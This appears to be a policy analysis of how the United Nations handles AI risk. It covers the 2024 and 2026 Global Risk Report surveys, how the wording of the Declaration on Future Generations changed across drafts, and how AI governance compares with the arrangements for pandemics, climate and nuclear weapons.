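The survey also asked when each risk would do significant harm to a large portion of humanity. For AI, 42 per cent of those who answered chose the next one to seven years, which the UN presents as 2025 to 2031. This was the highest share for any risk in that period, followed by a new pandemic at 41 per cent and a cybersecurity breakdown at 38 per cent.

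The finding attracted attention, as in IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, but is easy to misread. Respondents could choose only one period for each risk, so when 84 per cent said misinformation was already causing harm, at most 16 per cent were left for all the later periods. AI led the list for 2025 to 2031 partly because respondents did not agree that it was already causing harm on this scale. The question was also about when the harm would come, so someone who expected AI to cause moderate harm by 2031 would have given the same answer as someone who expected a catastrophe.

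The result shows that many respondents thought of AI as a near-term problem, while they saw some other dangers as more distant. For the period from 16 years ahead to 2050, 35 per cent expected a space-based event, such as a solar storm that disables satellites, and 29 per cent expected a disaster caused by geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate.

### Why AI was a "Global Vulnerability" and weapons of mass destruction were not

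The UN gave AI, biorisks and new pandemics its "Global Vulnerability" label, which marks important risks that institutions are poorly prepared for. Climate change inaction did not receive the label, because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk. Weapons of mass destruction did not receive the label either, although their scores for importance and preparedness were within 0.1 of AI's.

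The website for the first edition, the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report 2024*, has an interactive chart that plots importance against unpreparedness. The chart describes its upper right corner as "the greatest area of vulnerability" but does not show where that corner begins.

Readers can approximately reconstruct the boundary from the scores by assuming that a risk qualifies if its preparedness score is below 1.05 plus one-tenth of its importance score. This limit is a slanted line on the chart, so a more important risk can qualify with somewhat better preparedness. Under this rule, AI narrowly qualifies, with a preparedness score of 4.1 against a limit of 4.15, while weapons of mass destruction narrowly miss, with a score of 4.2 against a limit of 4.16. Allowing for rounding, the rule gives the same result as the UN for 27 of the 28 risks.

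The exception is the proliferation of non-state actors, such as terrorist and criminal groups, which scored 30.8 for importance and 3.9 for preparedness. Technology-driven power concentration scored the same for importance, and respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it, at 4.1. Yet the United Nations called power concentration a Global Vulnerability and left out non-state actors. No sensible rule based only on the two scores would produce that result, so UN staff seem to have used some judgement in choosing the risks.

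The difference in preparedness ratings between AI and weapons of mass destruction is also too small to mean much. Each risk received fewer than 200 ratings on average. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error would be about 0.2, twice the gap between the two risks. A second survey of similar people could easily have reversed their order.

Weapons of mass destruction also missed the label, for the questionable reason that respondents rated institutions highly for identifying the risk. They gave institutions 4.8 for identification but only 3.8 for limiting the damage, one of the lowest ratings in the survey. If they had given 4.4 for identification, the average would have been 4.1 and the weapons would have qualified. But governments have known about nuclear weapons since 1945, and identifying the risk helps little if nobody can cope with the weapons being used.

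The UN recommends Global Vulnerabilities to decision-makers as priorities for international cooperation. Respondents rated AI and nuclear weapons almost the same, but an official who read only the list of 11 might conclude that they were more worried about AI.

### What changed in 2026

The UN collected responses to its second survey between 19 February and 24 April 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The first survey ran at a similar time of year and had about 200 fewer respondents.

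The United Nations reports in its summary of the results that concern about AI and frontier technologies, "including the risk of power concentration", rose sharply. Biorisks and new pandemics fell more in perceived importance than any other risk. Climate change inaction still ranked first, although respondents considered environmental risks as a group slightly less important than before.

Neither this summary nor the press coverage gives AI's new importance score or its rank among the 28 risks. Scores in the middle of the 2024 list were so close together that AI could have risen many places by gaining only two or three points.

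The published findings show part of the new ranking. AI has almost certainly overtaken new pandemics and biorisks. In 2024 it was only 1.1 points behind new pandemics and 1.3 behind biorisks, and it then rose sharply while they fell more than any other risk. AI is still behind climate change. Its position relative to weapons of mass destruction is unclear, because concern about those weapons also grew in several regions.

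Respondents again had little confidence in the UN system's ability to deal with technology. Xinhua reported these places for preparedness, where 28th is the worst:

| Risk | Place for preparedness in 2024 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-driven power concentration | 21st to 23rd (tied) | 22nd |
| AI and frontier technologies | 21st to 23rd (tied) | 24th |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 26th or 27th (tied) | 26th |
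| Geoengineering disasters | 21st to 23rd (tied) | 27th |

AI's place in the preparedness ranking has hardly changed, so opinion about AI changed mainly in how important people thought it was. Its preparedness score may have fallen further than its place suggests, because the ranking could stay much the same if the scores for most risks fell together. Guterres wrote in the foreword, as quoted by allAfrica, that respondents saw the institutions expected to respond as "less able to act".

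### Did large-scale war rise in importance or in imminence?

The most widely reported result of the 2026 survey was that large-scale war rose 16 places, but accounts differ on which ranking it rose in. The UN News story carried by allAfrica reports that war climbed 16 places "up the rankings". *联合国报告：大规模战争在全球风险排名中迅速攀升* (尚, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese report, also describes a rise in war's overall rank among the 28 risks. But Xinhua's English version and Hürriyet Daily News describe a rise in imminence, meaning how soon people expect the harm.

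Xinhua's figures must refer to imminence rather than importance. War was already tenth for importance in 2024, so it could have risen by at most nine places, fewer than Xinhua reported. Xinhua also reported that biodiversity decline fell 17 places, more than any other risk, but according to the UN's summary, biorisks and pandemics fell the most in importance.

The largest rises in imminence that Xinhua reported were for war, financial crisis, supply chain collapse and cybersecurity breakdown, the last of which rose seven places. AI was not among them, so the sharp increase in concern about AI was probably more about how likely or severe the harm would be than how soon it would come. Respondents in 2024 had already expected it fairly soon.

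Respondents came to see war as more important as well as more imminent. According to allAfrica, it was the only risk in the top six for importance, imminence, connections with other risks and lack of preparedness. AI ranked 24th for preparedness, among the bottom five, so it must have missed the top six on at least one of the other three measures.

### Regional differences

In 2024, AI was among the ten most important risks in two of the seven regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and Northern Africa and Western Asia. Pandemics and biorisks each made the top ten in two regions, and weapons of mass destruction did in only one. The table combines these UN results with the changes allAfrica reported for 2026.

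| Risk | Regions with the risk in the top ten in 2024 | Reported change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | All seven | Still ranks high everywhere |
| Biorisks | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; Latin America and the Caribbean | Out of the top ten everywhere |
| New pandemic | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; Sub-Saharan Africa | Out of the top ten everywhere |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Northern Africa and Western Asia | Entered in Central and Southern Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania |
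| AI and frontier technologies | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; Northern Africa and Western Asia | "AI-related risks" entered in Europe and North America |

The phrase "AI-related risks" could refer to the main AI entry, to technology-driven power concentration, or to both. In Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, respondents became more worried about AI's harms and about the growing power of technology companies. There is no report on whether AI kept its place in Northern Africa and Western Asia.

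Europe and Northern America affect the worldwide score most because 46 per cent of respondents came from there in 2024. If the share was similar in 2026, a modest rise there would have raised the worldwide score more than a large rise in any other region.

The results are less certain for regions with fewer respondents. Only 90 people answered from Eastern and South-Eastern Asia in 2024, 71 from Northern Africa and Western Asia, and 27 from Oceania. With 71 people and the same assumed spread as before, the margin of error would be nearly three points, more than enough to move a risk into or out of a top ten. The regional results suggest that concern about AI was already strong in parts of Asia before it spread in the West, but they are too uncertain to establish this. The survey also did not ask respondents why they were concerned. Those in Asia might have feared job losses, surveillance,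 military uses of AI or dependence on foreign companies.

### How the World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI

The World Economic Forum ran the survey for its 2026 report between 12 August and 22 September 2025. Respondents judged how severe each of 33 risks would be over different periods.

They ranked AI much higher over ten years than over two. "Adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th for the two years to 2028 and fifth for the ten years to 2036. The World Economic Forum notes that no other risk rose as far between the two lists. Frontier technologies came last over two years and only 25th over ten.

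These results are very different from AI's 17th place in the UN's 2024 ranking, but the two surveys asked different questions. The UN asked about harm by 2050, gave AI one score for the whole period, and counted likelihood as well as severity. A respondent who expected AI to cause little harm by 2028 and a great deal by 2036 could have contributed to both a low rank and a high rank in the Forum's survey, and to a middling one in the UN's.

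The two surveys are easier to reconcile on timing. The largest group of UN respondents expected serious harm from AI between 2025 and 2031. The Forum's two-year list covers only part of that period, but its ten-year list covers all the years that were still ahead. Many people in both surveys therefore expected serious harm within about a decade.

In its two-year list, the Forum ranks some of the harms people fear from AI separately, with misinformation and disinformation second and cyber insecurity sixth. AI makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier, so respondents may have expected it to cause harm by 2028 even though AI itself ranked low. In a separate chapter on the following decade, the Forum considers AI's possible effects on jobs, societies and global security.

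UN respondents gave environmental risks slightly less weight in 2026 than in 2024. The World Economic Forum also found that these risks had fallen in its two-year ranking, though they remained top priorities over a ten-year horizon. More urgent events may have drawn people's attention away from them, which seems more likely than a sudden improvement in the environment.

### Whether the danger has grown or only the attention

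Two surveys are the minimum for a trend, and these two did not follow a fixed group of people, so the average could have moved because different people took part. Some people may have answered both surveys, but responses to the first were anonymous, so the UN cannot easily measure how individuals changed their minds.

Regional differences alone probably cannot explain the rise in concern about AI. If people in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia had scored AI three points higher than everyone else, doubling their share of the sample from 8 to 16 per cent would have raised the overall score by only about a quarter of a point. The mix of professions and the choice of people to invite could matter more. People already worried about AI might also have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire about global risks in 2026 than in 2024.

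However, concern about AI grew in Europe and North America and in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and concern about power concentration grew too. Chance differences in sampling are unlikely to explain all of these increases. The rise in concern is therefore believable, but its size will stay uncertain without scores and margins of error for both years.

Concern about a danger can rise or fall without the danger itself changing, as the fall in concern about pandemics suggests. The United Nations introduces that finding by saying that, six years after COVID-19, "attention has shifted". The time since the last pandemic does not make a virus any less likely to spread from animals to people. Respondents might have believed that better vaccines and surveillance had reduced the threat, but a simpler explanation is that they were thinking about it less.

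The danger from AI and the attention it receives have probably both increased. More capable systems give people better reasons to fear misuse and loss of control. Many respondents will also have started using AI at work between the surveys, which could have made them more or less worried. The break-in at Hugging Face cannot have influenced them, because it happened almost three months after the second survey closed.

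Concern about AI could fade as concern about pandemics did. After several years without a serious accident, respondents might lower their ratings even while developers were building more dangerous systems. The UN could guard against this by asking the same people the same questions in every edition and printing their answers beside estimates from specialists in each risk. In the first edition, it could have printed the University of Denver's unpublished estimates, which it already had, next to the survey scores.

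## What does the Declaration on Future Generations say about AI?

The Declaration on Future Generations does not mention artificial intelligence, and neither do its zero draft and three numbered revisions. Member states promised only to harness the benefits of "existing, new and emerging technologies" and to mitigate the risks. The adopted text mentions climate change, but not pandemics or nuclear weapons.

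### Guterres's case for people not yet born

Guterres expanded his 2021 ideas about future generations in his first policy brief, the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023). He defined these generations as all the people who will come after us, and he expected more than 10 billion births before the end of the century. He did not include today's children and young people, who can already speak for themselves.

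Guterres argued that today's decisions are already shaping the lives of future generations, although nobody can ask them what they want. He thought governments should therefore preserve future generations' ability to enjoy human rights and to decide for themselves what they need. He saw "no trade-off" between this and helping people now. If governments had done more about global warming and pandemics earlier, he wrote, the world would be much closer to its development goals today.

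Guterres was right about pandemics, because a country that prepares for one also protects its living citizens. AI could involve a trade-off, because slower development might reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe but delay medical treatments that would save people alive now. He did not discuss such cases.

He warned that several dangers could permanently compromise the welfare "or very survival" of future generations. These included climate change, pollution, "inadequate stewardship of emerging technologies" and "poor management of extinction-level threats". Advanced AI could come under either of the last two, but he did not name it. AI appears only in an annex listing international texts that refer to future generations, including the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Governments had already connected AI with future generations when they adopted that text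 at UNESCO.

Guterres suggested sixteen things that a declaration could contain. Four of them would have been especially useful for AI:

- a statement that we live in an era of "existential threats" and "catastrophic risks";
- a duty to protect future generations from "foreseeable harms" caused by what we do or fail to do today;
- the safe development of technology, as one of the issues on which governments should protect future people's interests;
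- a commitment to the continued existence of humanity.

He also wanted a permanent commission on future generations under the General Assembly. One of its tasks would have been "future-proofing", which he defined as making institutions better at securing humanity's long-term survival and dealing with extreme risks.

### What member states adopted

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". It has ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions.

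The principles and commitments cover most of what governments do, including peace, human rights, poverty, gender equality, migration, education and the return of cultural property. The actions describe how governments should take the future into account. Governments promised to use foresight and impact assessments, coordinate their ministries, and prepare for "future global shocks, crises and challenges". UN bodies would help any state that asked.

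The Declaration contains none of the four items useful for AI. The words "catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the adopted text, the zero draft or any of the three revisions. The two ambassadors leading the negotiations left this language out of their first draft, so it was not lost during the negotiations, as the Emergency Platform was. The ambassadors had consulted governments beforehand and may have expected objections, or they may have wanted a more hopeful document.

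### The envoy that Guterres has not appointed

Under the brief, a Special Envoy for Future Generations would advise and lobby but not run programmes. The envoy would speak up for future generations in UN debates, help governments judge the long-term effects of their policies, and draw on the UN Futures Lab and scientific advisers. An envoy could have chosen to work on AI, but Guterres did not include it in the job description.

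During the negotiations, governments became less supportive of appointing an envoy. The first two drafts encouraged Guterres to appoint one and the third requested it, but the adopted text only takes "note" of his proposal.

On 7 October 2024, Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, announced that Guterres would create the post of special envoy on future generations (World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy, *One Big Step Closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations*). Tilbury (2026) writes in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that Ryder expected an appointment "in the coming weeks". But in June 2025 the member states' budget committee refused to fund the post. UN staff completed the terms of reference, but the UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and continuing reforms.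 Guterres had still not appointed anyone when Tilbury reviewed progress in August 2026.

Money may not be the only obstacle, since the School of International Futures' *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* reports that philanthropic funding exists for the post. Adam Day made the case for an envoy in October 2025 in the United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. The UN is cutting its budget under the UN80 reform programme, and Day argued that an envoy could help governments decide which of the UN's many tasks matter most in the long run. His examples of long-term problems were rising seas, changing populations, pollution and the unequal benefits of technology.

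Guterres's predecessor listed a high commissioner or special envoy as one option in 2013, but governments did not pursue the idea. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably make the decision.

Some less visible work has continued, though it isn't specifically about AI. Tilbury reports that Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations, have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations among member states. The Secretary-General's office was also to set up a network of contact people across the UN, with a first meeting planned for early 2026.

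The General Assembly will review the Declaration at a high-level meeting during the session that begins in 2028. The zero draft had offered more follow-up, including an annual forum as one option. Guterres or his successor must write a report for the high-level meeting. According to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(c)*, UN staff had not begun to collect material for the report in early 2026, though their deadline for starting was the end of March.

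### How the wording on technology changed

The ambassadors of the Netherlands and Jamaica issued the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), dated 26 March, and followed it with *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*. Each version has one guiding principle and one commitment on technology. The Youth Cafe's *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* gives the zero draft's full wording.

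| Version | Principle | Commitment | Refers to the Global Digital Compact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 March 2024 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" technology | Mitigate risks "in a constructive and safe manner" | Yes |
| First revision | Adds "ethical" | Unchanged | Yes |
| Second revision, 2 July | Unchanged, but marked as a placeholder | Unchanged, but marked as a placeholder | Yes |
| Third revision, August | "Responsible and ethical use" of science and technology | Mitigate risks through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance" | No |
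| Adopted text, 22 September | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |

The change to the principle matters most for advanced AI. The early drafts called for the technology itself to be safe, while the adopted text calls for people to use it responsibly. People could use AI responsibly and still lose control of it by accident. The adopted principle also calls for an "open, fair and inclusive" environment for technological development, with no mention of safety.

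Negotiators also removed the word "safe" from the commitment. In return, they extended it to existing technologies, which would include AI systems already on the market. They replaced governance "at the global and regional levels" with governance "at all levels", which brings in national regulators. The promise to "mitigate the associated risks" stayed in every draft. Overall, though, the language on risk weakened, and most of the commitment is about sharing technology with poorer countries.

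The second revision does not explain the placeholders. Diplomats were negotiating the Global Digital Compact at the same time, so the ambassadors may have been waiting for its wording.

Until July, the commitment was for governments to manage technology "as outlined in" the Pact and the Compact. The adopted Declaration does not mention the Compact, so someone who read only the Declaration would not learn that the technologies included AI, or where to find the more detailed promises.

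Removing the reference may have had one advantage. The Declaration's commitment, unlike the Compact's, is not limited to civilian technology, so a government could cite it in a debate about military AI.

### Climate change, health and nuclear weapons in the same drafts

| Version | Climate change | Health | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | "Guarantee climate justice" through urgent action | Guarantee future generations' right to the highest standard of health | Not mentioned |
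| First revision | Urgent action, noting the importance of climate justice | Adds resilient health systems | Not mentioned |
| Second revision | Climate justice is now important only "for some" | "Protect" replaces "guarantee"; adds access to vaccines and medicines | Not mentioned |
| Third revision | Adds that countries have different responsibilities | Protect the right to health for present and future generations | Seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons" |
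| Adopted text | "Reaffirm the importance of accelerating action" | Unchanged | Not mentioned |

Negotiators weakened the climate commitment too, but one of the ten principles is still that governments should urgently address the causes and effects of climate change. A climate campaigner can quote that principle to a minister, whereas someone worried about AI would first have to persuade the minister that "emerging technologies" includes the danger they mean.

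No version of the Declaration mentions pandemics, but the text does refer to vaccines and resilient health systems, which a country needs in any pandemic. The commitment on technology gives governments much less guidance on what to build or buy to prevent an AI disaster.

The phrase on nuclear weapons lasted only a few weeks and was missing from the text that governments adopted in September. The ambassadors had sent out the third revision in August under a silence procedure. Surasky's *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) reports that "some delegations and one group" then objected to several paragraphs. The drafts do not record who opposed the phrase, though the nuclear-armed states had the most obvious reason to.

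The absence of AI is weak evidence that governments thought it harmless, because they also left out nuclear weapons, which they have discussed at the UN since the 1940s.

### Does a duty to future generations include preventing an AI catastrophe?

The Declaration does not name AI, but it could still imply a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe. Someone who promises to look after a child also promises to protect it from dangers that nobody listed. Governments promised to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations, and an AI catastrophe could damage those interests permanently. Governments can make such a catastrophe less likely, for example by requiring developers to test their systems before release, and on this argument they ought to.

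The Declaration's definition of future generations is hard to apply to human extinction. It covers generations "who will inherit this planet", but after extinction there would be none. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from ever existing harms them. Guterres had suggested a commitment to humanity's continued existence, based on a 1997 UNESCO declaration, which would have avoided this problem.

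In practice the difficulty is limited, because an AI system that killed everyone would also harm people alive at the time, whom governments already have a duty to protect. The difficulty does not arise if people survive. For example, if a small group used AI to take permanent control of a large part of the world, later generations would exist but would live without the rights that the Declaration promises to everyone.

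Supporters of faster AI development could also appeal to the Declaration. It promises future generations the opportunity "to thrive in prosperity", and advanced AI might make them much richer and healthier. But if those benefits arrived ten years late, they would still reach almost everyone born in later centuries, while a permanent catastrophe would leave those people with none. A delay would mainly harm people alive today. The Declaration also asks governments to meet their needs, but it gives no guidance on how to weigh them against those of people not yet born.

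Uncertainty about AI does not defeat the argument, since people sensibly insure their homes against fires they do not expect. But it makes the duty vague, because a government that accepted the whole argument would still not know how much economic growth to give up to reduce a risk that experts estimate very differently.

The argument is weaker as an account of what member states agreed, because they softened the duty during the negotiations. The zero draft refers to "our obligations to future generations", but the drafts from July onwards refer to "our pledge" instead. Negotiators also changed the "rights" of future generations to thrive into an "ability" and then an "opportunity". The remaining promise is a good moral reason to reduce the risk from AI, but it would be of little use in a legal argument.

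### What foresight and precaution would require

Suppose a government is considering whether to help pay for a company's next, much larger AI system. To follow the Declaration, it would assess the future effects of doing so, including those on people born decades later. Foresight staff would consider futures in which the system escaped control or gave the company too much power. The ministries for industry, defence and health would discuss the results. The government would also invest in its ability to deal with the shocks it had identified.

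This would be an improvement on most technology policy. But the government could still fund the system after an assessment found serious risks, because the Declaration sets no level of risk at which it should stop. Member states also promised only to promote "the use of" such assessments, so they could meet the commitment without assessing any AI system.

The adopted text has no wording on foreseeable harm. In the zero draft, governments acknowledged that the challenges facing the world were "more foreseeable than in the past", but the first revision left this out. The duty that Guterres proposed covered harm from inaction, so a government could not easily have excused itself by saying that it had taken no action. It could still have argued that an AI catastrophe was too speculative to count as foreseeable, but this would have been hard after Guterres's own advisory board warned of existential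 risks from AI in April 2023.

The Declaration also contains no general precautionary principle. It recalls the 1992 Rio Declaration, whose precautionary principle is about environmental damage. From the second revision onwards, negotiators asked for "evidence-based" assessments and planning. This is sensible for schools and pensions, where governments have decades of data, but a government could use the same phrase to justify delaying action on a kind of disaster that has never happened.

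### Why the Declaration may change little

Governments had made similar promises many times before. In his brief, Guterres counted 394 General Assembly resolutions that mention future generations and cited an estimate that nearly half of all written constitutions do too. He warned that states would repeat their pattern of "strong rhetoric" with no practical means of acting on it unless they had a permanent forum, but member states then agreed to one review meeting.

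The Declaration contains no targets, so even a sympathetic reviewer in 2028 will find it hard to say whether a government has kept its commitments. *One Year in Practice* (Arakkal, West and colleagues, 2025), a review from the School of International Futures, a non-profit that promotes long-term government, describes two cases that show a clear contrast with climate change. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a national target of cutting emissions by 40 per cent by 2030. The country had already met the target, and the judges found it inadequate and unfair to later generations. The International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to prevent serious harm to the climate.

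Neither court needed the Declaration, because the Hungarian judges could rely on their constitution and a number written into law, and the international court could rely on existing environmental law. A judge asked to protect future generations from advanced AI would have much less law to rely on.

A non-binding text can still lead to stronger rules. Tilbury reports that on 4 March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations and presented it as a contribution to the Pact. The Commission promised to use foresight and impact assessments in its policymaking and to report on progress in early 2028. The strategy's other main subjects are opportunities, such as jobs and housing, and differences between regions. Officials could apply the new assessments to AI, but they are more likely to start with those subjects.

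### Proposals to connect the Declaration with AI

*Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a 2025 Stimson Center brief by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, noted that nobody had yet tried to reconcile the Declaration with the Global Digital Compact. It argued that AI policy and policy for future generations both need a long view and a precautionary approach, and made two proposals.

The first is a Global AI Foresight Network, in which governments, companies and researchers would continuously exchange information. Its members could look for early signs of change in AI and compare possible futures. They could also use "backcasting", which means choosing a good or bad outcome and working backwards to the decisions that would lead to it. The network would complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

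The first Global Risk Report has no scenario in which an AI system escapes control. The network could write one and ask governments what they would do. However, the proposal does not oblige companies to share their test results. The brief lists bias, economic disruption, cyberattacks and AI weapons as risks, but not loss of control, so the network would also need members who would raise it.

The second proposal, an Earth Stewardship Initiative, would turn the inactive Trusteeship Council into a forum for reviewing how the world manages shared resources and global public goods, including AI. Its members would examine the long-term consequences of decisions and of failures to decide. Yusuf and colleagues thought the UN80 reforms were a good opportunity for this. But Guterres proposed a similar use for the Council in 2021 and had dropped the idea by 2023 because member states did not support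 it. Governments have also refused to pay for an envoy, so they seem unlikely to agree to a new council.

### AI in the first year of practice

Arakkal and colleagues collected 24 case studies for their review, published in September 2025, a year after the Summit. Only one mentions AI. It covers a May 2025 meeting at which Uruguay's parliamentary futures committee hosted legislators from 19 countries in the Americas and the Caribbean. The legislators discussed AI governance alongside climate change, ageing populations and the state of democracy, and practised foresight methods. They adopted a declaration in Montevideo that commits their parliaments to using foresight and considering fairness between generations. The review mentions no AI law or safety measure that resulted from the meeting.

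The other cases include a citizens' assembly on Norway's national wealth, a futures caucus in Kenya's Senate and a commission founded by a traditional kingdom in Cameroon. Several began before the Declaration existed, including Ukraine's foresight project and the South African lawsuit against new coal power, which both date from 2021. These cases therefore show interest in future generations but not the effect of the UN text. Bills in Australia and Ireland to create commissions for future generations lapsed.

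The School also surveyed 32 experts from its own network, who were probably better informed about the Declaration than most people and more favourable to it. Even so, when asked to rate from 1 to 5 how aware officials in their country or region were of it, none of the 30 who answered chose 4 or 5.

When asked which subjects the Declaration could do most to advance, 69 per cent of respondents chose climate action. The results list eleven subjects, including housing, health care and education, but not AI or any other technology. The School held five discussions with diplomats about using the Declaration, which covered UN reform, the African Union, development finance, social development and the Sustainable Development Goals. The Group of Friends could hold a similar meeting on AI before the 2028 review without a new mandate or envoy.

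## What do pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons have at the UN that AI lacks?

In the Pact for the Future, member states dealt with climate change and nuclear weapons largely by promising to carry out existing treaties. They had no such treaty on AI, so they promised to set up a scientific panel and hold a dialogue. Both now exist, and the panel warned in its first report that AI could lead to catastrophe. But the UN still has no procedure for raising the alarm about a dangerous AI system and no agency responsible for responding to one.

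### How the Pact describes the four risks

Near the start of the Pact, reprinted in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), heads of state and government declared that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks". They said that human choices cause many of these risks, but did not define the terms or name the risks. The Declaration on Future Generations has no similar statement, so anyone who wants to show that governments have acknowledged existential risk has to cite this sentence from the Pact.

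The United Nations' July 2024 draft was slightly stronger because it warned that the world might tip "irreversibly" into persistent crisis. Negotiators later removed "irreversibly", which had been the best clue to what they meant by "existential".

Governments used their most serious language for nuclear weapons. In Action 25 they agreed that a nuclear war "would visit devastation upon all humankind", recommitted themselves to eliminating the weapons, and made removing the danger of nuclear war their immediate goal. They called climate change "one of the greatest challenges of our time" and promised to speed up their work under the climate treaties. Two of the 56 actions have climate change in their titles, and one of those is about finance.

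The Pact for the Future has no action specifically on pandemics. The most relevant promise is in Action 26, on disarmament, in which governments agreed to get better at anticipating and preventing biological risks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. That would include a virus designed with AI. According to the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future*, Guterres said that the Pact included measures for an "immediate and co-ordinated response" to complex shocks such as pandemics. That description was generous, because Action 54 only asks him to consider approaches to such shocks.

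Governments addressed AI separately under peace and security, under science, and in the Global Digital Compact. In Action 27, they promised to advance talks on lethal autonomous weapons "with urgency" and to keep assessing the risks of military AI. The action's title refers to risks from the "misuse" of new technologies, which leaves out the risk that a system escapes the control of well-meaning developers. The chapter on science describes AI mainly as a way to speed up development. The Compact's section on AI covers its effects on sustainable development and on people's well-being and rights, while the Compact's warning about "new risks for humanity" refers to emerging technologies in general.

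### The five functions compared

A UN system for a global danger could have binding rules, a regular scientific assessment, a formal way to raise the alarm, an agency that can respond, and its own funding. The table shows which of these exist for each risk.

| Function | Pandemics | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding obligations | International Health Regulations | Paris Agreement | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections | None |
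| Regular scientific assessment | Reports on preparedness, but no standing scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A single study of nuclear war, due in 2027 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Formal alarm | Emergency declarations by the World Health Organization | None | For nuclear accidents, not for war | None |
| Agency that can respond | World Health Organization | No single agency | International Atomic Energy Agency, for accidents | None |
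| Dedicated money | Pandemic Fund and a WHO emergency fund | Several climate funds | The atomic energy agency's budget | Donations to the Panel |

None of the four risks has every kind of UN arrangement. Climate change has no formal alarm, but it hardly needs one because warming takes decades and scientists measure it continuously. The lack of an alarm matters much more for AI, because a system could spread to other countries in hours.

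### Binding obligations

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. A government must be able to detect outbreaks, and it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that one might become an international emergency. Amendments that took effect for most countries in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency".

Governments adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without finishing an annex on how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they will receive in return. The Agreement is not in force, because states cannot sign it until the annex is adopted, and 60 of them must then ratify it. Negotiators originally aimed to complete the annex by May 2026. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least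 half of that as a donation. The text also states that the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, a reassurance similar to those in the drafts on emergency platforms.

The Paris Agreement requires each party to publish a new climate plan every five years and to report on its progress. But governments choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. They can also leave, as the United States did for the second time in January 2026.

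Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The parties failed to agree on a final document at the last two review conferences before the 2026 one, in 2015 and 2022. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

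For AI, the UN has only the voluntary promises in the Compact. National and regional rules exist, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that some contradict one another. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument around the world, from laws to company codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

### Regular scientific assessment

This is the only function AI has, and in some respects the arrangement is better than for the older risks. The General Assembly created the Panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. The members first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. They will report every year and can issue shorter briefs on urgent subjects between reports.

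The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, works much more slowly. It finished its sixth assessment in 2023 and is now working on the seventh. Hundreds of scientists write each assessment, and governments then approve the summary line by line. This takes a long time, but a government cannot easily dispute a sentence it has approved.

No government had to approve the AI report. Members of the AI Panel serve in a personal capacity, and their report represents a "broad consensus" that does not commit any member to every point. A yearly report without line-by-line approval suits a technology that changes quickly, but a government can dismiss an unwelcome finding as the opinion of 40 people.

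Nuclear war gets less regular study than AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 experts on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, the first such UN study since the 1980s. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. The experts are to report in 2027 and have no mandate to continue after that. Pandemics have no equivalent of the IPCC either, though a board founded by the WHO and the World Bank in 2018 reports on how well prepared the world is.

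AI also has a major assessment from outside the UN, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It brought together the work of more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated its advisory panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report and also co-chairs the UN Panel, which cites it repeatedly. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams would be.

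### What the Scientific Panel said about catastrophe

The UN Panel wrote that the gap between AI's fast-improving abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It discussed all three dangers that earlier UN documents tended to blur or leave out.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that AI could allow novices to carry out attacks that once needed experts, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but the Panel said that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, are still poorly understood.

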